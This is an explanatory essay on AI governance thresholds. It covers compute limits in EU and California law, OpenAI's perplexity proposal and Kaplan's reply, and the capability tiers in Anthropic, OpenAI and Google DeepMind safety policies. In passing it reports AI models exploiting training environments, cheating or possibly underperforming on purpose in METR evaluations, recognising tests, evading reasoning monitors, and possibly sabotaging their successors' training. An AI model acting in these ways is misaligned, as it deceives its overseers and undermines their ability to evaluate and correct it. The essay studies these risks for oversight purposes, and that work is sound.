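A developer whose model exceeds the EU's compute threshold can still argue that it doesn't pose a systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing one, for instance because of its autonomy or use of tools. The American state laws have no such procedure, so more depends on which compute developers have to count. Most training starts with *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict text, followed by *reinforcement learning*, in which it practises tasks and the training process rewards good results. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* gives SB 53's definition, which includes the compute used for reinforcement learning and any other material modification.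 The recitals to the EU Act also include the compute a developer uses to generate artificial training data.

A developer becomes a "frontier developer" under California law once one of its models exceeds the training compute threshold. But it must publish a transparency report only for models above that threshold, so it can release a capable model just below it without a report.

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how many models are above each threshold, because developers often keep their training compute secret. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI training, counted more than 30 above 10^25 by June 2025. Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), a law firm, reported that only a few had reached 10^26 and cited an Epoch forecast of about ten by 2026.

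Such estimates can be well off. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that people tend to overestimate the compute behind its models. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that McCandlish said most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, are still above 10^26, which is compatible with McCandlish's statement because it covers only most of the models.

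### How the same number comes to mean something else

Better algorithms do most to make a compute line out of date. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less compute each year to reach the same capability. After t years, the compute they need is

C(t) = C(0) / 6^t

so an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 that the line for large developers should be 10^25. At Epoch's rate, that tenfold cut would make up for only about 15 months of progress.

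Training budgets have also grown, so whether a fixed threshold is too high or too low depends on its purpose. As budgets grow, the EU's threshold covers more models well behind the frontier, which its systemic-risk rules weren't meant for. California's law is about catastrophes, which the California Assembly describes as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. For that purpose, the threshold is increasingly too high, because more efficient training produces models below it that are just as dangerous as older models above it.

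Reinforcement learning has made training compute harder for outsiders to estimate. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and that the change roughly coincided with a greater focus on reinforcement learning. Compute used for reinforcement learning counts under SB 53, so a developer can't avoid the law by shifting compute there from pretraining. But an outsider who knows a model's size and the amount of data it was trained on can work out only the pretraining compute. To estimate the rest, they would also need to know how many attempts the model made at its practice tasks, which companies rarely publish.

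Users can also use more compute on each answer, which training totals don't include. Suppose a model solves a difficult programming problem with probability p on each attempt, and a program can recognise a correct solution. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds only 5% of the time would have a 92% chance of solving the problem in 50 attempts. A law based only on training compute treats the model the same whether it makes one attempt or 50.

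In *distillation*, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Training a model with eight billion parameters on two trillion tokens takes about 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the American threshold of 10^26, but distillation can give the small model some abilities that took far more compute to develop. The bill that New York's legislature first passed in June 2025 addressed this by covering models distilled from frontier models if the computing cost exceeded $5 million.

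An agent can also combine several models. Suppose the letting agency's supplier uses one to plan repairs, one to read the mail and one to check bookings, and each took 8 × 10^24 operations to train. None of them reaches even the EU's threshold, although their combined 2.4 × 10^25 exceeds it. Adding up the compute wouldn't help much, though, because one good model with access to a bank account might be more dangerous than three mediocre models together.

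### The case for keeping a compute line

These problems would be decisive if compute alone had to identify dangerous models, but its defenders usually want it only as a first filter to determine who must test their models and report the results. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer does some unnecessary testing, and the results can show that stricter requirements aren't needed.

A filter also has to be easy to apply. California's technology department must review the definitions in SB 53 every year and consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. A compute threshold is much simpler to apply than any test of dangerous capabilities, and a university laboratory can multiply three numbers to see in advance that it is far below the threshold. Outsiders can't easily verify compute while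 companies keep their figures secret, but an inspector with access to a data centre's records could check them.

This defence works less well for the models that the filter misses. Nobody has to test them, so people may never learn that they should have been included. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy. If the most efficient developers stay below 10^26 operations, California will get the least evidence about capable models trained with little compute, which it would most need to understand to set a better threshold. The California Legislature already acknowledged in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

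### Company size and designation

California also uses a revenue threshold, which an Assembly committee added in July 2025 to spare smaller start-ups. The committee set it at $100 million, and the final law raised it to $500 million. Developers who meet only the compute threshold have lighter duties.

Revenue appears in audited accounts, and a better algorithm doesn't put a company below a revenue threshold. But a laboratory with billions from investors and nothing to sell has no revenue, however capable its models are. A Michigan bill would instead cover anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on any one model, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, lists valuation, capital raised, research spending, revenue, compute and staff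 numbers, and separately requires that the company have AI systems with frontier capabilities.

All these tests assume that the dangerous models belong to large companies. That is probably true for now, but it may not stay true as distillation spreads and training gets cheaper. In November 2026 California published recommendations that would make this assumption less important. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies.

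Officials can also designate individual models for regulation, as in the EU, which lets them cover a small but capable model that falls below every numerical threshold. They have to find the model, gather evidence and defend their decision, so designation suits exceptions better than routine cases. AI companies' safety policies mostly define thresholds by what a model can do.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

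In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a different number. *Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts text. If p_i is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token of a text before seeing it, then over n tokens

log-perplexity = −(1/n) × (ln p_1 + ln p_2 + … + ln p_n)

and perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better. Researchers call the log-perplexity of a model after its first stage of training its *pretraining loss*.

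Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's models on 22 November. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage, in which Pachocki argues that surprising new capabilities come mainly from better compression, which perplexity measures. He expects more of them when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. 机器之心 reports that an unreleased OpenAI model was already at 0.732. Under the proposal, developers would agree on a limit and not cross it until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough, for instance with a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

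OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want limits that can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, with proof of adequate safeguards before anyone passes each limit. They call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ", but they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

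Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it falls when the pretraining algorithm improves, even if compute stays the same. It also keeps changing after models reach the top score on ordinary benchmarks, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

Comparing losses between companies' models is harder. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which spreads the uncertainty in a passage over more tokens and lowers the average per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 140, the first will have a log-perplexity 40% higher. Anthropic's published loss for Claude Fable 5.2 is 0.237 and OpenAI's for GPT-6.2 Astra is 0.761, which clearly doesn't mean that Claude predicts text three times as well. A shared limit would need to test every model on the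 same text, kept out of all training data, and score it per character rather than per token.

A model can have lower, and therefore better, perplexity than another on the same text and still be less accurate. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a more confident model gets lower perplexity only if its accuracy rises enough to justify the confidence. Suppose one model answers yes-or-no questions with 70% confidence and is right 80% of the time. Its perplexity is about 1.7. A second model always answers with 99% confidence and is right 85% of the time, but its perplexity is about 2.0 because perplexity penalises confident mistakes heavily. A rule that restricts models whose perplexity falls below a set limit would therefore restrict the less accurate model first.

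### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own losses, welcomed the idea of shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

One is that pretraining loss can't register what a model learns afterwards. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch capabilities index:

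| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A pretraining loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss leaves out. Pretraining loss does reflect better algorithms, whereas California's compute total includes reinforcement learning but doesn't account for better algorithms.

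Kaplan also expects developers to game the limit. They could change how pretraining ends, or train partly for a different objective, and get a higher loss without making the final model weaker. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so developers would give up almost nothing by doing this. Making a model look worse on a broad index of capabilities is harder, because the developer must either sell a worse product or lie about what the model can do.

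The remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments, and a model can learn to exploit a badly designed one instead of doing the task. To support the objection, Kaplan compared four Claude models that went through similar later training. Scores for misaligned behaviour in automated tests fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. This is weak evidence, as Kaplan partly concedes, because the largest model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. OpenAI has contrary evidence that models with lower loss can do more without writing down their reasoning, which leaves people less to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but thinks better monitoring models can compensate.

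The two companies' positions are closer than the exchange suggests. Pachocki had proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning while adding measures of the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how far AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators inside the companies would help check these, and the companies would have to wait before using a new model to work on its successors. The added measures are better at showing what a model can do, but most are available only after training, when the company has already paid for the model and has a strong incentive to use it.

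## Capability thresholds in company safety policies

The safety policies of the large AI companies are built from capability-triggered rules called *if-then commitments*: if a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company will have certain safeguards in place before releasing it or, for the worst dangers, before developing it further. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with one, including Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

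### From a threat to a safeguard

The biological weapons threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, starts with a *threat model*, an account of who could use an AI model to do harm and how. In this case, someone with basic scientific training follows the AI model's advice to make a known biological agent.

The company then sets the capability threshold. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it gives such a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed year matters because if OpenAI compared each model with whatever people could already use, every release might look like a small step, even if the steps added up to a large increase.

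OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers and decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached the threshold. It tests a version that almost never refuses, with the best tools and settings available, because a determined attacker would try to get around the refusals. It treats the results as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, since people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. If the scores are worrying, it can follow up with slower work, such as expert consultations or laboratory trials.

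OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group considers the model's scores when judging whether it has reached the threshold, but the scores alone don't determine the outcome. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the group's recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

The last step is to apply safeguards, which depend on the model's capability level. At the "High" level, OpenAI must have security controls against theft while developing the model and protections against misuse before releasing it. The next level, "Critical", includes a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent. If a model reaches this level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, which it had not done when it wrote the framework.

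A rule that takes effect when a model gains a specific ability has a good chance of staying valid, because the people writing it don't need to guess when a model will become dangerous or how its developer will train it. But they do need to describe the ability well enough for someone to recognise it later.

### Anthropic's safety levels

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted safeguards into *AI Safety Levels*, or ASLs. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and the stricter ASL-3 in detail. It left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about what later models could do. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records nine versions:

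| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Introduces AI Safety Levels |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Separates capability thresholds from safeguards and doubles the interval between evaluations |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes and splits the one for AI research in two |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excludes more kinds of insider from the threats that ASL-3 security must stop |
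| 3.0 | February 2026 | Rewrites the whole policy |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarifies the threshold for AI research |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Rewords the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Rewords the threshold for AI research again and changes who sees complete risk reports |

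Leaving the higher levels undefined was reasonable as long as someone defined them before a model reached them. Anthropic had committed to defining the evaluations for each level by the time it had models at the level below. Version 2.1 of its policy dropped that commitment because dangerous abilities develop at different rates, so a model may be close to a threshold in biology and far from one in AI research. Anthropic promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

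In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and published its lapses, which are still listed on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). The most recent evaluations had been three days late. Staff had replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy with better ones, although the policy arguably required a formal amendment first. Some evaluations had left out basic ways of improving a model's performance, such as letting it write out its reasoning. In one domain, the tests weren't designed to establish the required safety buffer for a sixfold increase in *effective compute* (training compute adjusted for better algorithms).

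Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and they do look minor, but they are useful evidence of how detailed instructions become outdated. The staff who swapped the tests may have broken the policy's text but probably served its purpose, and the sixfold buffer required predictions that nobody knew how to make. Version 2.0 therefore replaced rules with standards, in Kaplow's terms, by removing several numbers and calling for a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold.

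It also moved evaluations from every three months to every six, or sooner if effective compute had grown fourfold, because the shorter interval had made staff test often at the expense of testing well. But a longer interval needs a larger margin of safety. If an ability doubles every D months and the company tests every T months, the ability can grow between tests by a factor of

2^(T/D)

Time horizons grow about 1.8 times in six months at METR's early doubling time of seven months, and about 3.2 times at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months. A six-month interval therefore protects less than it used to, even though nobody changed it. The fourfold trigger would help only if the faster progress showed up in effective compute.

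### Why fixed levels proved ambiguous

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. In explaining its 2026 rewrite, the company counts this as a success for the if-then design (Anthropic, 2026). It says the requirement pushed it to develop better *classifiers* at a reasonable cost. Classifiers are models that scan requests and answers and block dangerous ones.

The thresholds worked less well, and Anthropic found them "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models began to pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

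One problem is that quick tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but they can't establish that it has. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, says the same of some evaluations. If a model fails an exam on laboratory methods, for example, it probably can't teach them to a novice, but passing the exam means it can solve only one of the novice's problems. As models improve, the quick tests stop ruling anything out, and the company has to rely on evidence that is slow and expensive to collect.

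The letting agency could have the same difficulty deciding whether its AI agent can handle a whole repair without help, which would mean it needs a second signature. Suppose the agent handles eight repairs out of ten alone, and a clerk has to correct an address in the other two. The manager could argue in good faith that the agent can or can't handle a whole repair, and would probably be tempted to say it can't, because that would require fewer signatures.

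In such cases, Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI has done the same, and its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had Critical abilities in cybersecurity. Applying stricter safeguards under uncertainty is a sensible default when they are not too burdensome. But Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, and it could not make a strong case for action while it was unsure whether its own model had crossed one.

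Anthropic also rewrote the policy because governments had moved more slowly on AI safety than it expected, and because the safeguards for the higher levels looked impossible for one company to achieve. The think tank RAND's top standard for protecting models from theft is meant to stop the most capable state hackers, and RAND had described it as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it decided that this would defeat their purpose.

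### Plans, recommendations and Risk Reports

Version 3.0 splits the old commitments into what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies and what it thinks the whole industry should do, and lists both for each of four capability thresholds. If AI could automate AI research, for example, the industry recommendation is for developers to make a strong argument that neither a leading state nor any employee, including the chief executive, could steal or misuse the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plans for that threshold include ambitious security research and complete logs of its AI development, which other AI systems would search for problems. Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry recommendations if other companies don't, so it has dropped its earlier commitment to hold back models without adequate safeguards.

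Under the recommendations, developers would present arguments instead of lists of controls. Anthropic still uses "ASL-3" as a name for protections it already has, but it found lists "overly rigid" for models that don't exist yet. Developers can fit an argument to the model they end up building, but Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that they may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument.

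Anthropic puts goals with dates into its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. They aren't binding, but the company reports publicly on whether it meets them. One goal from February 2026 was to develop an internal method for finding *jailbreaks*, which are ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. The method had to find at least as many serious jailbreaks as all the outsiders Anthropic pays for finding them, combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system, compared it with several months of outside work, and declared the goal complete in October, almost three months early. Only Anthropic could check that result, although an outsider could have checked the date.

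*Risk Reports* are the main new source of evidence. Every three to six months, Anthropic must describe the threats it considers, what its models can do, how well its safeguards work, and how much risk remains. It must also explain why the benefits justify that risk. Each report covers all publicly available models, and unreleased ones that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis.

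The August 2026 report ran to 186 pages and revealed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows how the company now makes its case for safety. The chapter on *misalignment* (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) builds on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. It then lists reasons the claims could be wrong and includes a review of the assessment by Claude, which is interesting but hardly an independent check.

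A report of this kind can reveal problems that a threshold can't. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in the biological safeguards, which Anthropic disclosed in the August report. A capability test would have found nothing new, because the model hadn't changed. The August report also raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", a gradual change that a threshold can't represent.

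Anthropic still writes the reports about itself. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes the added transparency but notes how much depends on self-reporting. Outside reviewers can help by catching errors. When METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the first Risk Report, from February, it found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". Yet the policy requires such a review only if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. This requirement therefore depends largely on a threshold that Anthropic has already had to redefine twice.

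### What "double the rate of progress" means

A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress that probably results from automating the research.

Acceleration counts as dramatic if Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities. The doubling is relative to both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research. Automation must also be a plausible cause of much of the doubling, so that even greater acceleration looks likely if the trend continues.

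The policy defines doubling the rate of progress as making two years' worth of normal progress in one. If developers normally triple their compute each year, and better algorithms make each unit of compute three times as effective, then effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9 per year. Because progress multiplies, two such years give a factor of 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate means growing by a factor of 81 in one year, not 18. If normal growth is a factor of g per year, double the rate is g². An equivalent test is whether the time capabilities take to double has halved.

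Doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling the rate of progress in capabilities. If their experiments have to wait for chips, researchers may write code in half the time and still make discoveries at much the same rate. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, which readers found compatible with either meaning. Version 3.1 specified progress in capabilities.

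Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy covers a case in which a chip shortage would have halved the rate of progress, but AI researchers doubled it again. Progress would continue at its old rate, with AI responsible for half of it. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might continue if the two effects kept cancelling out. This decision makes the threshold easier to apply, since people can observe actual progress but can only estimate what would have happened without AI. However, a company could come to depend on AI for most of its research without crossing the threshold, until the AI could replace everyone. METR had raised a related objection, that the February report's argument overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

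### How the other thresholds changed

Anthropic also reworded its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Version 2.1 introduced a threshold for models that could substantially improve the weapons development of a moderately resourced state. Since version 3.3, the threshold has applied to models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. The policy describes a hypothetical team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. A model reaches the threshold if it lets this team do work for which, with only the best AI models of 2023, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

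The new wording gives evaluators a more definite question, and Anthropic says it fits the threat better. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that it is also narrower, because it leaves out every other way a model could help. For instance, a model might make a team's existing scientists much more productive without replacing the specialist the team lacks. This seems a correct reading of the text. Whether the omission matters depends on how far missing expertise is the main barrier, which outsiders are poorly placed to judge.

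An older threshold concerned *autonomous replication and adaptation*, roughly a model's ability to copy itself, obtain resources and keep running without human help. Anthropic concluded that the abilities it first described didn't justify ASL-3, so version 2.0 of its policy reduced the threshold to a checkpoint, which leads to more testing but doesn't automatically require stronger safeguards. The autonomy tests had used tasks that take an expert two to eight hours as their benchmark. GPT-5 passed the lower end of that range on METR's software tasks within two years of version 1.0.

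People learn most about a capability threshold when a model gets close to it, so we should expect companies to revise thresholds at that point. A strict reading would also burden the company most then. Readers can rarely tell from the text of a revision whether the company was influenced more by what it had learned or by the wish to avoid that burden.

Anthropic wrote its first policy when language models were, by its own account, essentially chat interfaces. Its chemical and biological thresholds still fit that kind of use, since they concern a person or team who wants to do harm and gets help from the model. The ASL-3 classifiers fit it too, because they look for dangerous requests and answers. The current policy has a separate threshold for autonomous action, which applies when people rely heavily on AI systems that have access to sensitive assets and could plausibly commit sabotage. Anthropic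 expects this threshold to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's original 2023 framework rated models low, medium, high or critical. The 2025 version dropped the two lower ratings, which had no practical effect, and tracks abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI (2026) said in May that this framework was still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

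Two of the three High thresholds describe a model that assists people. In biology, the model helps a novice. In self-improvement, its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The High threshold for cybersecurity already includes automating an attack from start to finish, and the Critical thresholds go further towards autonomy. For example, a model connected to laboratory equipment reaches the Critical threshold for biology if it can produce a biological threat without human intervention.

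OpenAI sets its Critical level for self-improvement at either an AI research scientist better than any human or progress at five times the 2024 rate, sustained for several months. Assuming again that effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, it grows about 1.7-fold in three months. It would grow threefold at Anthropic's doubled rate and nearly 16-fold at OpenAI's fivefold rate. A model would probably reach OpenAI's High level before either threshold, but that level requires only stronger security.

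Thresholds for misuse only need to measure what a model can do, because the person misusing it supplies the intention. When a model acts by itself, its tendencies also matter, and they are harder to test. OpenAI therefore distinguishes safeguards against a malicious user from safeguards against a misaligned model. For the second kind, the company might argue that the model can't act alone, that it reliably follows human values or instructions, that monitoring would catch it, or that it lacks the access to do harm.

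The 2023 framework treated autonomy as one category. The 2025 version moved most of it into "Research Categories", for risks that OpenAI can't yet measure well enough or that mainly weaken other safeguards. These categories include acting over long periods without direction, deliberately doing badly on evaluations, and undermining safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls this change a clear improvement, but notes that cybersecurity is the only tracked area whose threshold triggers safeguards against misalignment. If a model can act over long periods and has reached High in any area, the framework lists a report on such safeguards only as a "potential response".

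OpenAI wrote the Frontier Governance Framework mainly to meet California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. Much of its text on biology and cybersecurity repeats the older thresholds and calls them "tiers". But the laws widened its coverage. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion in 2025, and the new framework covers harmful manipulation, as the EU code does, though it defines no tiers for it. The new framework also sets a lower threshold for harm. The Preparedness Framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the new framework uses California's figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion. If the letting agency's agent spent all the owners' money, the loss would still be far below both thresholds.

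The new framework also has tiers for loss of control, which describe a model's own conduct. In the middle tier, a model does long, complex tasks about as well as an expert and can reliably evade detection, even by people or software reading its written reasoning. In the highest tier, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is escaping control. OpenAI calls most of this exploratory. Every six months, the company must consider whether to update the reports on its most capable models, and it must assess the whole framework at least once a year.

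### Google DeepMind's earlier warnings

Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024. It uses *Critical Capability Levels*, each defined as the minimum capability a model would need to cause a particular severe harm. The current version, 3.1, is the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April. Its distinctive feature is an *alert threshold* set below each critical level, which should warn the company if a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or move the alert threshold.

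Setting an alert threshold below the critical level addresses the problem of capabilities growing between tests. The framework doesn't specify how large the gap between the two should be, and an alert has no fixed consequence. The company analyses the model and makes a plan, which may include resetting the alert threshold if the company finds that the model is still far from the critical level. Resetting is sensible after a false alarm, but after several resets in a row, an outsider might wonder what result the company would treat as a real alarm.

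Version 3.1 also added *Tracked Capability Levels*, which cover significant but less than severe risks and bring in proportionate safeguards earlier. For misuse, the update also raised the security standard to cover insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assessed that model's biological and related risks against both tracked and critical levels.

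Google DeepMind's misuse levels, like those of the other companies, start from a person with harmful aims. They cover models that assist with weapons or cyberattacks, or that such a person could use to manipulate people on a large scale. The treatment of autonomous action has changed more. The first version of the framework had a domain called autonomy, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. The second, from February 2025, addressed *deceptive alignment*, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims. Version 3.1 has a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, which roughly means a model's ability to act unnoticed and understand its own situation, such as being in a test. A model that reaches this level can still be acceptable if the company judges it very unlikely to have harmful tendencies.

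Under the framework, safeguards against misuse must be adequate only before external release, because the threat is an outside user. For models that could automate AI research or evade oversight, safeguards must also be adequate before high-risk internal use. Covering internal use suits AI agents better than a rule that starts at release, since a company's own agents may write its code and run its experiments for months before any customer sees the model. But the requirement doesn't apply to further development, so the company can keep training such a model while it works on the safeguards.

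## Whether capability thresholds are noticed in time

A capability-triggered rule works only if someone notices that a model has reached the threshold and safeguards are ready before anyone can use the new ability to do serious harm. AI keeps improving while people test models and prepare safeguards, so the threshold has to be set below the level of ability that would be dangerous.

### How large a margin a threshold needs

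The growth in ability between two evaluations is only part of the margin, because ability also grows while the company builds the safeguards. Suppose it doubles every d months, evaluations come every E months, and the safeguards take L months to build. In the worst case, its models reach the threshold the day after an evaluation. Nobody finds out for E months, and the safeguards are ready L months after that. By then ability can have grown by a factor of

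2^((E + L) / d)

At METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the factor is about 3.2 if E and L are both three months, and about 10 if both are six. If a model becomes dangerous once it can do a job that takes an expert 40 hours, the threshold needs to be about 12.5 hours on the quicker schedule and four hours on the slower one.

The letting agency could start requiring a second signature in an afternoon, so its L is close to zero. But if the manager tests the AI agent only once a year, in January, E is 12 months and the factor is again about 10.

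The formula also gives the time available for a chosen margin. A threshold at a quarter of the dangerous level allows two doublings, or 7.2 months. If the safeguards take six months to build, the company has to evaluate its models about every five weeks.

L, the delay in putting safeguards in place, is the easier of the two delays to eliminate. The company can build the safeguards before it needs them, or it can stop developing and using the model until they exist. A pause substitutes for a margin because the company's own models stop improving, although its competitors' models don't.

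All this assumes that ability grows steadily, but new models arrive in steps. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report includes among its limitations the possibility that relevant abilities change suddenly with scale. If one new model can be three times as capable as the last, a margin of 3.2 covers little more than one release. The formula also assumes that an evaluation takes no time and gives the right answer. METR's time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3. If a test could overstate the safe distance by that much, a margin of 3.2 would have to grow to about 7.3.

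Being able to complete longer tasks doesn't always mean doing more harm, since a spending ceiling limits the letting agency's losses however long the AI agent's time horizon is. In other cases harm rises abruptly. An attacker who can't complete the last of ten steps gains little from a model that can do the first nine, but a great deal once it can do all ten. The formula can be used to calculate how early to act, but only after someone has worked out the level of capability at which the danger begins.

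### Why a test can miss the threshold

A test is *saturated* when models get nearly everything right, so its scores no longer separate good models from better ones. METR's curve for time horizons can illustrate the problem. If 50 tasks each take a person four hours, and b, the steepness of the curve, is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon solves 25 of them on average, and one with an eight-hour horizon solves 33. A model with a 40-hour horizon solves a little over 45, and one with an 80-hour horizon a little under 48. The horizon doubles in both comparisons, but luck could easily explain the second difference in scores.

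Some of the tests that companies rely on have already become too easy to measure further gains in capability. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on that document, notes that the company's best task-based tests of AI research have saturated. The Decoder reports that METR can barely measure Claude Mythos, and the title of Kinniment and colleagues' November update describes capabilities as getting harder to measure. Harder tests are slow to produce because skilled people have to do each new task first, which may now take them a week per task.

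Another problem is weak *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to do as well as it can, for instance with better prompts, better tools or more attempts. A tester who does this badly will underestimate the model. If better tools later double what it can do, the company loses one doubling, or 3.6 months, of its margin without training a new model.

A model could also underperform on purpose. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it had another AI read the model's written reasoning for signs of this and asked OpenAI to complete a checklist about whether the results might be misleading. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped establish that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming strategically. It also found many instances of cheating, which makes scores too high rather than too low. METR expected that extending the approach to more capable models would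 take considerable work. The approach also depends on models writing down their reasoning, which they increasingly don't need to do.

Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested. If it still tries, this matters less for tests of ability than for tests of how it tends to behave, because a model may behave better when it knows it is being tested. Anthropic concedes in its August report that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. For thresholds that depend on a model's tendencies, such as those for sabotage, a good result may therefore be weak evidence of how the model behaves outside the test.

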